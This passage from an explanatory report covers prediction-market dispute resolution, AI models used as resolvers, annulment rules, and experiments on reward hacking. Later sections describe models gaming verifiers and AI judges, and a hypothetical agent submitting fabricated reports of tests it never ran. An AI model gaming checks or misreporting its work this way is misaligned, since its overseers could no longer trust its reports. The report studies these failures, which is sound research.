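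Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote over the previous 12 months. But there were 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

### What the votes were about

Liu and colleagues collected the records of 3,323 votes from before June 2026. Voters ruled "too early" in 1,792 of them (54%), yes in 823 (25%), no in 640 (19%) and unknown in 68 (2%).

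A "too early" ruling means that the rules did not yet allow the proposed answer, even if it might later prove correct. For example, someone may have proposed "no" on a Tuesday when the event could still happen by Friday. Voters sided with the challenger in these cases, so most challenges that reached a vote corrected a mistake rather than tried to overturn a correct answer. The proposers probably weren't cheating either, since the reward for being right tempts them to move early and they lose their bond if they misjudge the timing. Liu and colleagues treat these cases as benign.

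The record is less informative about how often voters themselves err, because it sorts cases by the final ruling. The 823 yes rulings include any market that voters wrongly resolved as yes. One such market, on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, began with the kind of premature proposal that voters usually reject.

### The Ukraine minerals market

By March 2025, Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The price of yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, according to Malwa's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. The two countries had not reached an agreement. Polymarket had already clarified that it was too early to resolve the market, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine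 bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Someone proposed yes anyway, others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters upheld yes.

Public blockchain records also show how one large holder voted. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that a wallet called BornTooLate.eth held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, making it one of the five largest stakers, and voted yes.

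One person allegedly controlled the result. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a report that a single holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. Even if this is true, a ruling needs 65%, so other voters must have supplied more of the winning vote than the alleged attacker did. Those voters may have had bets of their own, misread the rules, or expected yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty.

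The motive is unclear too. The wallet's owner began buying tokens more than a year earlier, and the holding would have cost over $2 million, while the market's biggest winner made about $55,000. Somebody could have spread winnings over several accounts, but profit from this one market seems a poor reason to build up such a stake.

Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" and admitted that the market had resolved against its users' expectations and its own clarification. It refused refunds, saying this "wasn't a market failure", and promised to build monitoring to prevent a repeat. UMA said it was working with Polymarket to improve the experience of voters and traders. Polymarket's admission seems to conflict with UMA's claim, made in connection with the Strategy dispute, that its voters have never gone against a clarification.

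### What a false ruling must cost

A vote is secure against bribery and self-dealing only if the people who could force a false ruling would lose at least as much as they could gain. Let π be the most that anyone can gain from a false ruling, α the share of the vote needed to force one, and W the total stake behind the vote. Whoever forces the ruling controls at least αW. If the system takes all of that stake from them, the attack doesn't pay as long as

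$$\alpha W \ge \pi, \quad\text{or}\quad W \ge \frac{\pi}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the right answer is plainly no, and yes shares sell for two cents. Someone buys ten million of them for $200,000. If the buyer can get the voters to rule yes, the shares redeem for $10 million, a profit of $9.8 million. With a 65% threshold, the total stake behind the vote must be worth at least $15.1 million for the share needed to win to be worth more than that profit.

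UMA would have trouble meeting this condition. UMA's *Fact vs. Fiction* (2025) puts participation at around 23 million tokens per vote, and Devor gives a token price of 51 cents in May 2026, which implies a stake of about $11.7 million. Liu and colleagues compared the stake available at the time with the money bet on 3,029 challenged markets, and found 24 that UMA's voters could not have secured even by risking their entire stake.

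In practice, corrupt voters risk much less. UMA counts a vote as wrong only if it loses, so a corrupt majority keeps its stake and collects the honest minority's penalties. If holders of 15 million tokens tried to force a ruling and lost, the 0.1% penalty would cost them only about $7,650.

UMA's stronger defence is that an attacker would have to buy tokens at a rising price, and a successful attack would then make their value collapse. This works quite well against a newcomer, who would need to stake almost 43 million tokens, nearly half of all those in existence, to outvote 23 million honest ones at the 65% threshold. At 51 cents each they would cost 22 million dollars even if buying them didn't raise the price, so 9.8 million dollars would not make up for a collapse.

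It works less well against people who already vote. When 23 million tokens are voted, a group holding 15 million can decide the result. At 51 cents each, those 15 million tokens are worth $7.7 million, less than the profit from the ten million shares. UMA replies that the largest active voter had only 2.07 million tokens in September 2025 and that the top voters often disagree. But a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes.

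### Voters with bets of their own

A voter can have a reason to vote dishonestly even if she can't control the result. Suppose she has 100,000 staked tokens and loses 51 dollars if she votes for the losing side. If she also holds 10,000 yes shares, a yes vote pays whenever it raises the chance of a yes ruling by more than about half a percentage point. The same condition applies to tampering with an event, but here the cost is very small.

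Voters often have bets on the markets they decide. *Barron's* examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket votes and found that 36 involved voters with active bets on the market, all of whom voted in line with their bets. The *Journal* found such a voter in only about one dispute in five, perhaps because it matched wallets to accounts differently.

People also bet on what they believe, so an honest voter who had bet on yes would usually vote yes. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes had not changed the outcome and were "meaningless to the final resolution". That may be true of the votes he had in mind, but it doesn't show that conflicted votes couldn't change the result of a close one. Polymarket replied that the penalties give voters a strong financial reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, "regardless of any external position". But a penalty of 0.1%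 of the stake is a strong reason only for voters with very small bets.

### Review after the vote

Liu and colleagues propose to keep the vote and add a more trusted authority above it. Before each vote, token holders choose how much stake to put at risk on that market, and the vote goes ahead only if they commit enough to satisfy the security condition. The market pays out immediately after the vote, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a set period (48 hours in the simulations). During this period, anyone can post a bond and ask the higher authority to review the ruling. If the authority finds that voters backed a false answer, it lets the ruling stand but uses their stake to compensate the traders who lost.

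Voters can commit the same tokens to several markets, so the system also has to avoid counting those tokens twice. If a voter with a stake of 1 were the only backer of two markets that each needed 0.6, together they would need 1.2, more than her stake, and the system would postpone one of them.

The group proves that no set of voters can profit from a false ruling in a market that passes these checks. The proof assumes that someone always escalates a false ruling and that the authority always recognises it. Much of the security therefore depends on the authority. The vote keeps the authority's workload small, because premature proposals that voters reject never reach it.

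Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. If checking costs each voter $1 on average, a reward pool of about $120 is enough for 99% of the simulated markets. At $4 each, the pool rises to about $480, which is still less than one forfeited bond. The amounts are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. A ruling might then depend on how very few people interpret the evidence.

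Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not cover ambiguous questions. It assumes that each market has a correct answer that voters can find, and they name the suit and Strategy disputes as cases where this may not hold. If two readings are reasonable, the authority has no false answer to punish. It could choose one reading and take the stake of everyone who voted for the other, but voters would then try to guess which reading the authority would prefer.

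### AI models as resolvers

An AI model can read a resolution rule and the relevant news reports in seconds, and it has no financial stake in the outcome unless someone gives it one. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. For each question, all three models received the same web sources, up to ten in number and none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. Each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence.

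In one version, the models answered separately and the system counted their votes. In the other, they read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before the count.

| System | Agreement with Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

Wen and colleagues tested models on disputed Polymarket questions. The models matched the official rulings more often than a resolver that always answered no, which would have scored 59%, but they could search the web.

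Three models that were each right 82% of the time and whose mistakes were unrelated would be right about 91% of the time by majority vote. Kota's models, like Iyengar's judges, tended to get the same questions wrong, so voting barely improved accuracy. Agreement was 93% for sports, 66% for cryptocurrency and 58% for questions about companies.

The models sometimes lacked the evidence they needed. None of the ten sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models answered that he hadn't. They also sometimes inferred too much from missing information. When asked whether the S&P 500 had passed a certain level, they received only old forecasts and took the lack of a reported figure as a sign that it hadn't. One model mistook a question about the word "Star" in Taylor Swift's lyrics for one about a performer named Star.

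The S&P 500 case shows the value of UMA's "too early" and "unknown" options, because Kota's models had to answer yes or no even when the packet didn't contain the answer. Two of the three models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. Newer models would probably misread fewer questions, but they would still need the right sources.

The figures don't support Kota's claim that the result after debate was poor because confidently wrong models persuaded correct ones to change their answers. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, a net loss of two answers out of 3,567. The debate version was also worse before any debate. When all three models initially agreed, they were right 80% of the time in that version and 88% in the other, although the procedure was supposed to be identical up to that point. Some other difference between the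 two runs must explain most of the gap.

The most useful result is that the models' agreement and confidence can help show when to ask a person. When the three separate answers agreed and average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of the questions, they matched Kalshi's ruling 97.9% of the time. When the models split two to one, they matched it only 58% of the time. An owner could let the models settle the first group and send everything else to people. About one in 50 of the automatic rulings would still be wrong, and nothing would distinguish those from the correct ones.

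### Learning to please the judge

Nobody in Kota's experiment was trying to make the models err. But an agent whose reward depends on an AI judge has an incentive to make that judge err, and training can teach the agent how to do so even if nobody intends it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows the basic effect in language models optimised against a reward model, an AI judge that scores answers. A larger reward model stood in for true quality. With enough optimisation, the score from the judge kept rising while the score from the larger model peaked and then fell.

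Suppose the library's owner replaces her test suite with an AI reviewer and sets the agent an impossible job, so every acceptance is a mistake. At first, 90% of the agent's submissions contain no test report, and the reviewer accepts 5% of these. The other 10% include a polished report of tests the agent never ran, and the reviewer accepts 40% of those. As in the RLVR calculation, strong optimisation raises the probability of every accepted submission by the same factor, so the share with false reports approaches 47%. A real model would probably add false reports to every submission.

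The 88 changed answers in Kota's debates show that arguments, including bad ones, can sway AI resolvers. The models making those arguments had nothing to gain by winning. A trader with money at stake could also publish web pages for resolvers to find. The trader's best strategy would be to get all the resolvers to agree confidently on the wrong answer, because no person would then review it.

### Predicting the resolver instead of the event

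Unwritten rules that turn a yes into a no already give traders a reason to study old rulings, but a resolver can also rule yes when the event hasn't happened. If an event of probability *q* has a chance *a* of a yes ruling when it happens and *b* when it doesn't, a yes share is worth

$$b + (a-b)\,q$$

With a reliable data feed, *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, so the share is worth almost exactly *q*. If the rule is vague and voters are unpredictable, *a* might be 0.6 and *b* 0.4. A trader who discovers that the event's probability is 90% rather than 10% then learns only that the share is worth 58 cents rather than 42. She would gain more by finding out how the largest voters are likely to vote.

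UMA's voters also have to predict the ruling, because their pay depends on matching the majority. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the right answer is no but thinks there is a 70% chance that yes will win. Her expected penalty is 0.03% of her stake if she votes yes and 0.07% if she votes no. If enough voters reason like this, yes wins even though most of them believe the right answer is no.

UMA argues that voters can coordinate most easily on the truth. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who have to coordinate without talking often settle on an obvious choice, such as noon at a famous landmark. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that voters can coordinate equally well on a shared prejudice or misconception. She also argues that a dispute usually means there is no obvious answer, since otherwise the parties would have settled.

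That second argument is too strong for UMA, where more than half the votes concern proposals made too early. On those questions, guessing the majority and judging the case lead to the same vote. They lead to different votes on questions like the one about Zelensky's suit, where voters can do better by looking for a signal of how others will vote.

Polymarket's clarifications signal to voters how a market should resolve. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* describes them as the main way the platform now shapes outcomes, and says that voters usually treat them as authoritative. Polymarket's staff therefore decide many cases that formally go to a vote. Large voters can also send signals. UMA hides votes until the reveal to prevent copying and coordination, but voters can still announce theirs.

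A voter's announcement and a statement from Polymarket both moved a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On the evening of March 29, the price of "yes" rose to 96.5% without any new reporting. Devor traces the rise to a voter with roughly 10% of the vote, who had announced a "yes" on Discord. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds flipped, and the market resolved as "no".

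## Annulled, ambiguous and outdated questions

Sometimes a resolver has no good answer because the named source has stopped publishing or the event took a form the rules never mention. Metaculus then closes the question without scoring anyone. A market also has to decide what happens to the traders' money.

### Ways to close a question without an answer

Metaculus began distinguishing "Ambiguous" from "Annulled" in April 2023, so some older questions marked Ambiguous would now count as annulled. When a question's source is defunct, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent one, unless the question's terms rule this out.

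A substitute isn't always available. MNI's *October CPI May Not Ever Be Released; Payrolls May Be Partial* (2025) reports that nobody carried out the October household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, during the US government shutdown of late 2025. The October inflation report was also in doubt, and the statistics agency later cancelled it. Accrue's *October Inflation* was a contract on that report, due to resolve on its release. The nearest substitute, November's figure, describes a different month.

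Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) lets the exchange name a new source or postpone the date. If the exchange still can't determine the outcome, it divides the payout between the two sides as it considers fair. Other platforms have fixed rules. Manifold, which uses play money, cancels every trade if a market resolves as "N/A", and Polymarket pays 50 cents on each side if the answer is "unknown".

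Suppose one trader bought "yes" at 60 cents, another bought "no" at 40 cents, and the price of "yes" had risen to 80 cents when it became clear that the question could not be resolved as written.

| Rule | Yes share pays | Yes buyer's profit | No buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Even split | 50 cents | −10 cents | +10 cents |
| Last traded price | 80 cents | +20 cents | −20 cents |
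| Resolver's estimate of 75% | 75 cents | +15 cents | −15 cents |

Refunding traders when a question is annulled isn't neutral on Manifold, because it also takes back the profits of people who bought at 60% and had already sold at 80%. Paying each side 50 cents instead favours whoever holds the unlikely side. People who bought yes at 5 cents would get ten times their money, so they have an incentive to argue that the outcome can't be known.

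### Kalshi's Khamenei market

Kalshi applied the last-price rule in 2026 to a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under the market's rules, if he left office solely because he died, the contract would pay the last price traded before his death. US and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. According to *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, an industry newsletter's account, trading continued for hours while reports of his death circulated, and Kalshi kept promoting the market on its site. About $20 million changed hands that day before Kalshi paused the market.

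Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, then announced that the company would settle positions opened before the first strike at the last price before it. It would also refund everyone's fees, and refund the difference to anyone who had bought later at a higher price. The newsletter gives the last price before the strikes as 2 cents. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives a settlement price of 39.5 cents, the odds when the market closed. The two figures may belong to contracts with different deadlines.

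Kalshi told users that it had to settle this way to comply with US laws against profiting from death, according to WYSU (2026). Traders sued within a week, arguing in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that a leader who dies has left office. Other platforms settled similar contracts that way. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that PredictIt paid yes on a contract about Khamenei leaving office, and Gemini paid no on contracts about whether he would remain. Days after the strikes, Kalshi added its death rule to its general rulebook, along with a power to halt trading if it believes a death may be imminent.

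The rule changed what the price meant. Let *a* be the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive and *d* the chance that he dies in office before the deadline. If the price *c* stays the same until his death, a share is worth

$$c = a + d\,c, \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{a}{1-d}$$

The newsletter complains that prediction markets gave no warning he would be gone by the end of the month. Kalshi's price could not have given that warning if traders had read the rules, because a 1% chance of leaving alive and a 50% chance of dying would give a price of 2 cents. The complaint is fairer when applied to Polymarket, where death counted as leaving office and the price was 1% the night before.

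### Why annulment is not neutral

Consider again a yes share that costs 60 cents and has a 60% chance of winning. It gains 40 cents if it wins and loses 60 if it doesn't, so the expected profit is

$$0.6(0.40) - 0.4(0.60) = 0$$

Now suppose the holder can get a share *q* of the losing cases annulled, with a full refund. Only the remaining 1 − *q* of them cost him anything, and his expected profit becomes

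$$0.6(0.40) - 0.4(1-q)(0.60) = 0.24q$$

If he can annul a quarter of his losses, he makes 6 cents a share, or 10% of his stake. Whoever took the other side of the trade loses the same amount.

Traders who see this coming will pay more for yes. If the event has probability *p*, the price at which a yes share breaks even is

$$c = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the price rises to 75 cents although the event is no more likely. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule should also report 75%, because the platform won't score her on annulled questions. When a question can end only as yes or annulled, *q* is 1 and she should forecast 100% whatever she believes. Metaculus lists such questions among those it may have to annul.

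If annulment is equally likely in winning and losing cases, the price stays at *p*. But annulling 20% of each removes 20% of the expected profit from knowing more than other traders, so traders have less reason to do research.

Manifold user dreev gives an extreme example in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*. Someone opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets all his money on yes. When none arrive, he starts an argument about whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials, then suggests a refund would be fairest.

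A commenter describes a real market that came close to this by accident. Its creator listed the candidates for the 2024 US presidential election before Joe Biden withdrew, and nobody could add Kamala Harris. The moderators decided to annul the market only if she won, and changed the title to match. A bet on Donald Trump could then hardly lose, so its price should have been close to the maximum regardless of the polls.

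After a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to void and refund certain sports trades by people in the state, the exchange proposed in July 2026 to remove only the losses. Kalshi's *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026) describes a plan to sell these positions at their current price and pay the difference to anyone who had paid more. Traders with a profit would have kept it. Kalshi offered to cover the cost itself, so the plan would not have harmed the people on the other side of the trades, but it would have given the Michigan traders a free bet.

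### Should platforms annul freely?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, blocked Kalshi's plan. In its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026), the commission argues that traders would worry about losing today's trades "a week—or a year—later", and that prices would have to reflect this risk. Cancelling one contract can also hurt holders of related ones. A trader who buys yes on one exchange and no on another has little at risk until one of them annuls the question, which leaves her with an unhedged bet she never wanted. The commission was also defending its authority against a state court, which may explain why it treats even a single forced liquidation as a danger to the market.

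Manifold users also say that easy annulment rewards traders for keeping quiet about a defect in a question. A trader who notices that a question can be read two ways can bet on the reading that pays more without asking the creator which is right, then demand a refund if the creator rules against him.

Annulment can also distort the price in a market that somebody uses to make a decision. Dreev imagines asking traders whether he would be happy with a virtual reality headset, and annulling the market if their answer persuades him not to buy it. A trader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that he would be happy with it should bet on no. But if she convinces him not to buy it, she only gets her stake back, and if he buys it anyway and likes it, she loses. She therefore does better by staying out, and the price stays too high.

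The best argument for annulling a question is that a forced yes or no can punish people who read it reasonably. Annulment can also keep a question about what the asker wants to know. One Manifold user says she often wants to compare two outcomes and doesn't care about an unlikely third, so she states in advance that the third cancels the market. Bookmakers likewise cancel bets on a horse that drops out before a race. This changes the price if the horses that drop out would probably have lost, but bettors mostly want to know how a horse will do if it runs. Kalshi has a different rule for golf. If a player withdraws before the first round, contracts on whether he makes the cut settle at the last price Kalshi considers fair.

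Dreev accepts annulment when the creator has stated the condition beforehand. For defects found later, his rule of thumb is that a refund may be fair if the problem was equally likely to arise whichever way the event turned out. This is the equal-rates case in the calculation above, and it is hard to check because people usually discover an ambiguity only after something has happened. His alternative is to resolve a partly fulfilled question at, say, 75%. This avoids discarding everyone's work, but it lets the resolver choose from a range of answers and gives traders a reason to lobby for a higher or lower percentage.

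### Track records with missing questions

A forecaster's track record covers only the questions that the platform could resolve. Question writers tend to plan for the outcomes they expect, so questions with surprising outcomes are probably more likely to be annulled.

Suppose a forecaster gives the expected outcome a 90% chance on each of 100 questions, and it happens on 90 of them. Her Brier score is 0.09. If the platform annuls five of the ten questions that went the other way, her score improves to about 0.05. The expected outcome happened on about 95% of the remaining questions, so she also looks too cautious. If the platform publishes its list of annulled questions, a reader can at least work out that her full score lies between 0.05 and 0.09.

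Forecasters can add to the selection by spending their time on questions they expect to count towards their scores. According to the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, many Metaculus questions resolve as Ambiguous even though moderators edit them before publication, and experienced users have become good at spotting such questions.

It is hard to tell how much this affects real records. In a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a reader noticed that the post reported a Brier score of 0.126 for the platform's community forecast, while Metaculus' own page later showed 0.092 for roughly the same period. The cause is unclear and may have nothing to do with annulment, but the gap of 0.034 is large compared with the 0.001 difference between Metaculus' two methods of combining forecasts on questions resolved in 2021.

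### AI questions that aged badly

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In the original example, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence (the council) or because "they" advocate it (the demonstrators). In a 2016 contest using such problems, no program did much better than guessing.

Later that year, Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) asked whether the next contest would bring significant progress. The 72 forecasters gave it a 33% chance, and the question resolved as Ambiguous in June 2018. The website of Commonsense Reasoning, which promoted the contest, describes it as "run" in 2016 but only "offered" in 2018, and says that the sponsor and the $25,000 prize are no longer available. The question probably resolved as Ambiguous because the 2018 contest never took place,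 though this is an inference from the website's wording.

Three days after that resolution, Anthony (2018) asked about a later edition in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*. The community forecast was 88.7, and this question also ended as Ambiguous. By 2019, language models were getting more than 90% of such problems right in researchers' own tests. The forecasters seem to have judged the technology well but received no credit for it. People presumably cared whether machines could understand these sentences, but the questions depended on somebody organising a competition.

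The second case is Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019), which asked about laws requiring AI systems that imitate humans to reveal what they are. Its 213 forecasters put the chance at 23%, and Metaculus annulled it. The intended goal was probably to learn whether governments would make disclosure a general duty, but the title doesn't specify whose laws count or whether a law is "in place" once it passes or once it applies. California had a law from July 2019 against using undisclosed bots to deceive people about sales or votes. The European Union adopted a broader duty in 2024, but it was not due to apply until August 2026. Either law could have made the question hard to resolve, though there is no direct evidence that they led to the annulment. The choice of reading would have affected scores a lot, since a forecast of 23% has a Brier loss of 0.05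 if the answer is no and 0.59 if it is yes.

Metaculus' question on when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and announced is much more detailed. It requires a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test with hostile questioners and do well on a set of other tasks, including assembling a physical model. The criteria do not forbid training the system for these particular tasks, so a system could meet all of them without being very general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's author would feel this way about whichever system settles the question. It was a tiny play-money market about one person's opinion, so the figure is weak evidence.

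The criteria could also be too strict. A developer with a very capable system might never have it assemble a model in front of witnesses, and the question would then stay open. Metaculus partly addresses this by also accepting a credible statement from the developers that their system could do everything on the list. But this gives a company that would benefit from the announcement some influence over the resolution.

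### Dropped attempts and broken test items

People who train or score AI models also have to decide how to count attempts that end without a fair verdict. Suppose the library's owner gives an agent 100 programming jobs. It solves 60, gets 20 wrong and runs out of time on the other 20. If she counts the timeouts as failures, its success rate is 60%. If she drops them, as she would annulled questions, the rate is 75%. Dropping them is reasonable if her test machine crashed at random, but not if the agent got stuck on the hardest jobs.

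Faulty test items raise the same issue. In 2024 OpenAI had developers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in public software projects. It filtered out 68% of them, mainly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject valid solutions. GPT-4o solved 33% of the 500 tasks in the final set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the increase was not just due to the new set being easier. The developers had also judged the tasks themselves instead of looking for ones that a model had failed.

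Removing tasks because a model failed them would bias the score. Suppose a benchmark has 90 sound tasks, five that reject every answer and five that accept every answer. A model that solves 60% of the sound tasks scores 59%. If reviewers look only at its failures, they remove only the five tasks that reject every answer, and the score rises to 62%. Removing all ten faulty tasks would give the correct 60%.

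Dropping an attempt from training can affect what the model learns. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, includes a step that ignores answers cut off at the length limit. The researchers argued that a long answer may contain sound reasoning, and that penalising it for being unfinished gives the model misleading feedback. They reported that ignoring these answers made training more stable and improved results.

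Methods of this kind compare each attempt's reward with the average, then make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. An ignored attempt therefore has the same direct effect as one that earned exactly the average reward. A stuck model would do better to keep writing until it hits the limit than to give a wrong answer. This is an inference from how the update works, and a model may never learn to do this. DAPO also has a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit, which would discourage this behaviour. Another option is to let the model openly decline a flawed task, so that hitting the limit isn't its only way to avoid a failure.

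## Experiments on AI models trained and tested against checkable criteria

The earlier RLVR calculation did not settle whether training mainly makes a model more skilful or teaches it a reusable trick. Several groups have since trained models against an automatic check and then scored them with a stricter measure not used in training. Others have given already trained models tasks with a loophole and counted how often the models used it. The results differ on how much harm an imperfect check does. This may be partly because some checks have one loophole that works everywhere, while others accept scattered mistakes.

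### Obeying the constraint and ignoring the request

People often combine a request with a constraint on form, such as "explain this function" and "don't repeat any word more than five times". A program can check whether a response meets the constraint, but not how good the explanation is. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on about 95,000 such prompts and rewarded them only for meeting the constraints. They used five setups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the trained models on IFBench, a benchmark of requests with checkable constraints. A separate AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality of each response from 1 to 10.

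On average, training raised the share of responses that met their constraints from 27% to 45% and lowered the quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. One trained model, asked to explain a function without repeating any word more than five times, answered only "config", which met the constraint.

Ratings fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, so the loss of quality there brought no gain in compliance. They fell by 2.1 points on prompts where the model met the constraint only after training. Some loss might be acceptable in those cases, because a constraint can make a good answer harder to write.

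Larger models show signs of the same problem. One explanation by DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated 9.3 when the prompt set no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and was rated 2. In three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models, the version trained with RLVR met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. That training also covered other tasks, so the training on constraints may not be what made the answers worse.

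Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a response *y*,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right reflects whether the response meets the constraint, and the second reflects how likely the response would be given only the request. The constraint check is a proxy for the first term and leaves out the second. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation, so the second term would have penalised it heavily.

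The obvious fix is to add a bonus for text to which the original model assigns high probability. The group tried this on the smallest model, but it created another loophole, because repetitive text is very predictable and so earns the bonus. Responses more than tripled in length, and their quality fell further than it had without the bonus.

Their own method, CALIF, rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The researchers calculate how likely each answer is given the request alone, as an average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Call the result ℓ₀ for the constrained answer and ℓ₁ for the free one. If *r* is the fraction of constraints met and ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, a new response with likelihood ℓ earns

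$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response that fits the request worse than the original model's constrained answer gets no bonus. One that is more predictable than a natural, unconstrained answer gets no reward at all, so repetition is not rewarded. The results for the smallest model show that both limits matter.

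| Reward used in training | Constraints met | Quality rating | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22% | 4.0 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41% | 2.2 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 37% | 1.9 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 29% | 4.0 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43% | 2.2 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 31% | 3.5 | 780 |

Across the five setups, CALIF raised compliance to 35% and kept quality at 4.6. It gave up more than half of the gain in compliance, though presumably some of the lost compliance came from replies like "config". The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did much worse. When it was strong enough to restore the smallest model's quality, compliance rose by less than one percentage point.

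The quality ratings come from an AI judge instructed to look for depth, which may favour longer answers. Three other benchmarks, which score responses against detailed rubrics, gave similar results. Models trained on constraints alone beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons, compared with 40 for CALIF.

### Finding a rule or listing the examples

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and travels east, while train1 has a blue car and travels west. The intended answer is that a train travels east if it has a red car. A program checks whether the answer gives every train the right direction. The answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also passes, although it would be useless for any other train.

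To fix this, the group renames the objects and runs the answer again. Train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, while the colours and directions stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of train names fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. Nobody has to read the model's reasoning or judge what a genuine rule looks like.

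Helff and colleagues tested whether the check itself causes the behaviour by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed one. The first copy's scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, it scored about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, on the original check than on the renamed one. The second copy's two scores stayed together throughout.

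Since only the check differed, this is good evidence that a false positive can change what a model learns to do, though it comes from one run for each check and one type of puzzle. Renaming also blocks only the shortcut the researchers had in mind. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of features, and those descriptions would still pass after the renaming.

### Weak tests that did little harm

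The main evidence on the other side comes from ordinary programming tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a later project that added roughly a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained ten copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps each, rewarding five with the original tests and five with the extra ones. Zhang then used the extra tests to score every model on 292 problems outside the training set.

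The models trained on the weak tests received 8.4 percentage points more reward during training but scored only 0.2 points lower on the new problems. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest gap that would count as harmless.

The weak tests had rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged 48% of them to be wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 60%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test or an input that the problem did not allow. Stricter tests can therefore also be wrong, and counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the estimate.

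The small gap is less reassuring than it looks, because the models gained too little skill in training for the experiment to show a large loss. Both groups improved by only two to three points on new MBPP problems and by less than two on a second benchmark. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that improvement.

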